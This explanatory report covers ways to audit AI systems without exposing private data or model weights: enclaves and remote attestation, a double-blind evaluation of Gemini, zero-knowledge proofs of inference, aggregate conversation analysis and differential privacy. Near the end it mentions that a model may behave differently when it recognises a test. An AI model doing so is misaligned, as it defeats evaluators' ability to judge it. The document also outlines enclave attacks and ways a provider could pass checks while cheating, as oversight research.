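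Remote auditing takes little computing, but people have to read every program, and each follow-up question needs another review. So far, organisations have used it mainly in pilots. A case study on the British government's website, *OpenMined*, describes a project that ended in November 2023 and gave four outside researchers access to recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes an audit of an unpublished training dataset hosted by EleutherAI, a research group. The US standards institute NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's material.

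### Hardware that reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment, which engineers often call an enclave, is a protected part of a processor. It can run code that the machine's owner can't read or alter unnoticed. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the processor about which software the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the chain that leads from the software to the user's check:

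1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes.
3. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes, a new public key for sending encrypted data to the enclave, and a random number the user has just supplied. The random number rules out an old report.
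4. The user's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
5. If everything matches, the computer encrypts the user's data so that only that enclave can read it.

A matching hash is of little use unless somebody has read the software behind it. Trask and colleagues therefore want the source code to be public and to produce the same hash whenever anyone compiles it. A user can leave that work to others, because one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose that the software was swapped.

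Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. Apple lists the servers' software in a public log, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears there. Apple says the servers don't keep requests after answering them and that its staff can't read them. Researchers can inspect the published software and test it on a Mac. If the voter's assistant worked this way, her phone would carry out the checks without her noticing.

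She would still have to trust Apple. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is strong protection because the company running the computers and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so it would not need another company's cooperation. The checks protect the privacy of her question but don't test whether the answer is good.

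### Linking an audit to the reply

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses the same chain to connect a test result to the model people use. The company loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads her encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model and the test. A public log stores the statement. When a user sends a question, another enclave checks that its model has the same hash and returns the reply with a signed link to the score. The user learns that her reply came from the audited model without seeing the model or the test.

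The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves required it to run on ordinary processors. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost nearly 50 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction says the audits cost 21.7 times as much as graphics-chip inference, but that ratio is for the processor without an enclave.

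Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which slow a model down far less. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. Protection cut tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service operates. The slowdown is therefore a weak reason for a provider to refuse attestation, at least for models that fit on one chip. Cai and colleagues think the main barrier is that providers must choose to offer it.

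Some assistants can already be checked without exposing private data or the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave under a public policy. The policy lists the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt.

### A test that neither side could read

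On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation in which the company could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to an exam. A high score means little if the model has seen the questions in training. Running the evaluation through an ordinary API would have shown Google the questions, and giving the evaluators the weights would have risked exposing the model.

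The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, tested it with unused prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Both sides uploaded their material to an enclave on an H100 in Google's cloud. Each side then reviewed the other's code, and nothing could run until both had approved it. PySyft lets either side black out trade secrets in its code, provided the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.

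Google couldn't fully meet that condition. Parts of its code for running Gemini were proprietary, and AVERI accepted that the evaluators couldn't inspect them. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the general description of enclaves suggests. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps.

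The pilot was still an advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the old public model GPT-2 on five rows of a dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the earlier trial protected nobody's confidential material. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. They haven't yet extended the method to models that need many chips. Their report is evidence that a sealed test can work, but it gives no scores for Gemini, so readers can't use it to judge how safe the model is.

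### Weaknesses of the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get past enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues mention three kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. In an active attack, the machine's operator interferes with the enclave while it runs. In memory aliasing, an attacker makes two addresses refer to the same memory, which can let them reach protected data by an unprotected route.

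Physical access makes some attacks easier, and the company under audit may have the machine in its own building. An auditor who worries about deliberate cheating could insist on a data centre owned by someone else. Manufacturers fix many flaws with updates, and because the signed report covers the chip's internal software, a user can refuse to deal with a version that has a known flaw. However, that software is closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it as they can with the layers above it.

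Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers makes a false result less likely, because an attacker would have to defeat every chip to make the results agree. But it also puts the model and the questions in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company can use one to show that a particular model produced a particular reply to a given prompt. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the model's weights. The commitment doesn't disclose the weights, but it prevents the company from switching to different ones later. When the model answers a request, the company records the intermediate values and produces a proof that they follow from the prompt and the committed weights. The user's computer can check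 the proof without having the model.

Checking can take much less work than repeating the computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Doing the multiplication again in the usual way takes 5,000³, or 125 billion, small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare

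A × (B × r) with C × r

which takes 3 × 5,000², or 75 million. If C is wrong and each number in r has two billion possible values, the comparison misses the error at most once in two billion tries. Practical proof systems use more elaborate tests that also spare the checker from needing the matrices.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times for GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports them for zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The runs in the table used different hardware and amounts of text, so their times are only roughly comparable.

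| System | What it proved | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2, 16 tokens | 104 to 526 seconds, depending on model size, on 32 processor threads | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, one complete run | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one H100, averaged over batches of 24 | Yes |

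Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as performing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof takes up about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, which is acceptable for an auditor but not for a phone. A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of replies, as long as it couldn't predict which ones the auditor would pick. Each proof also leaks a little information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, so the present version suits only models whose weights are already public.

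All four systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Unless the provider serves the whole-number version, the proof may describe a reply that the user never received. According to a competing system's designer, FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text, and FlashProve by default proves only the most likely next token. Assistants, however, often choose tokens partly at random.

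*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random pieces of the actual floating-point computation. If half the work is wrong, ten independent checks would all miss it only about once in 1,000 tries. But a dishonest provider could keep preparing proofs in private until the checks happened to miss, so Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups. With this default, a provider could still skip just under half the computation in every reply and pass. Reducing that share to 10% requires 691 checks per group. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main complete demonstration took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

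With these proofs, the user doesn't have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but she still has to trust the mathematics and the programs that apply it. According to Solberg, a computer has checked the mathematical argument behind FlashProve, but its developers have only tested the programs. Somebody also has to confirm that the published commitment belongs to the model the company advertises. Song writes that customers of closed models still can't verify what a provider runs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 to sell such proofs, with early results from a single H100.

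### Letting the company describe its own conversations

Companies can also publish patterns across many conversations without letting outsiders read any of them. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and a description. The system drops groups with too few people and checks the descriptions for private details. An analyst could learn that many people ask for help with visa forms without learning who they are.

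Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes, in aggregate, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Classifiers based on a language model labeled each transcript by the user's goal, expertise and success. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. No outside group could have collected a comparable sample from volunteers. The classifiers also inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, which shows how much the full transcripts reveal to whoever holds them.

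The method protects users from outside readers but gives outsiders no independent check. Anthropic chose the questions, ran the analysis with its own model and decided what to publish. It did compare the classifications with automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. That supports the labels for the type of work, but it is weaker evidence that a session was correctly judged a success. Anthropic says it can't observe whether people went on to use the code.

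The study period includes the weeks in March and April when faults affected Claude Code. Anthropic reports that success rates rose over the seven months, but they could still have dropped for several weeks. With remote auditing, an outsider could have asked for the weekly success rate of people who used the same settings throughout. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also summarise or analyse material too sensitive for auditors to see. The auditor would be somewhat more independent if she wrote the AI system's instructions herself and compared a few summaries with the originals.

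### Adding noise to a count

Even a total can reveal something about one person. If an auditor counts the users who received harmful medical advice, then repeats the count without the voter, the difference reveals whether she was one of them. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the result. The formal requirement is that, for any set of possible results,

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

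and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, including her data can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105.

Suppose a company has records from one million users, and an auditor wants a count of harmful replies. The program counts at most one harmful reply per user, so adding or removing a person changes the total by no more than 1. A standard method then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. In 95% of cases the noise is smaller than ln(20)/ε, which is about 30 when ε = 0.1.

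| True count | Range of 95% of noisy counts |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,970 to 20,030 |
| 200 | 170 to 230 |
| 5 | −25 to 35 |

The noise hardly matters for the first count but hides the last one. A noisy count above 30 would occur 2.5% of the time if nobody had received a harmful reply and 4.1% of the time if five people had. An investigator looking for a handful of users whom an assistant encouraged to harm themselves would therefore learn almost nothing from the noisy count.

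Because the noise doesn't grow with the number of users, more data can make a rare but widespread harm measurable. Five cases per million would mean 4,500 cases among 900 million users, and an error of 30 would be trivial. Repeated counts increase the error. If the auditor wants a count every week for a year and the total ε must stay at 0.1, each count gets only 1/52 of it under the simplest accounting, and the range widens to about ±1,560. Choosing ε = 1 for a single count would narrow the range to ±3, but a person's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7. For very rare and serious cases, it is better to ask the people involved for permission to read their conversations.

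### What a valid proof leaves open

Knowing which model ran doesn't show that it behaved well. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the attestation was valid even though the model answered only 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A provider could truthfully advertise such a model as "audited", so users need the score and a description of the test along with the signature.

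A sealed test also covers only the topics in its prompts. The Singapore prompts concerned harmful content, so they can't show whether the same model understands different dialects or keeps private details out of its memory. Keeping the prompts secret from the company also prevents readers from judging their quality. Evaluators could publish prompts once they stop using them. The model still receives every prompt and may behave differently if it recognises a test.

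Enclaves and proofs can't guarantee that the company supplied the right material. If an auditor's program counts harmful replies inside an enclave, the signed report identifies the program but doesn't show that the log was complete. The company could have removed the worst conversations beforehand. Removing them would be riskier if the company published a hash of each day's full log and sent every user a receipt for their own chats. Users could then check that their chats were included without showing them to anyone.

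With an attested assistant, the voter could confirm which model and system prompt produced her answer about the Senate candidates. Attestation wouldn't show whether the search results were true, since they come from outside the enclave, and Song's proofs don't show whether external tools return true information either. Finding out why the assistant relied on a single newspaper would still take repeated tests.
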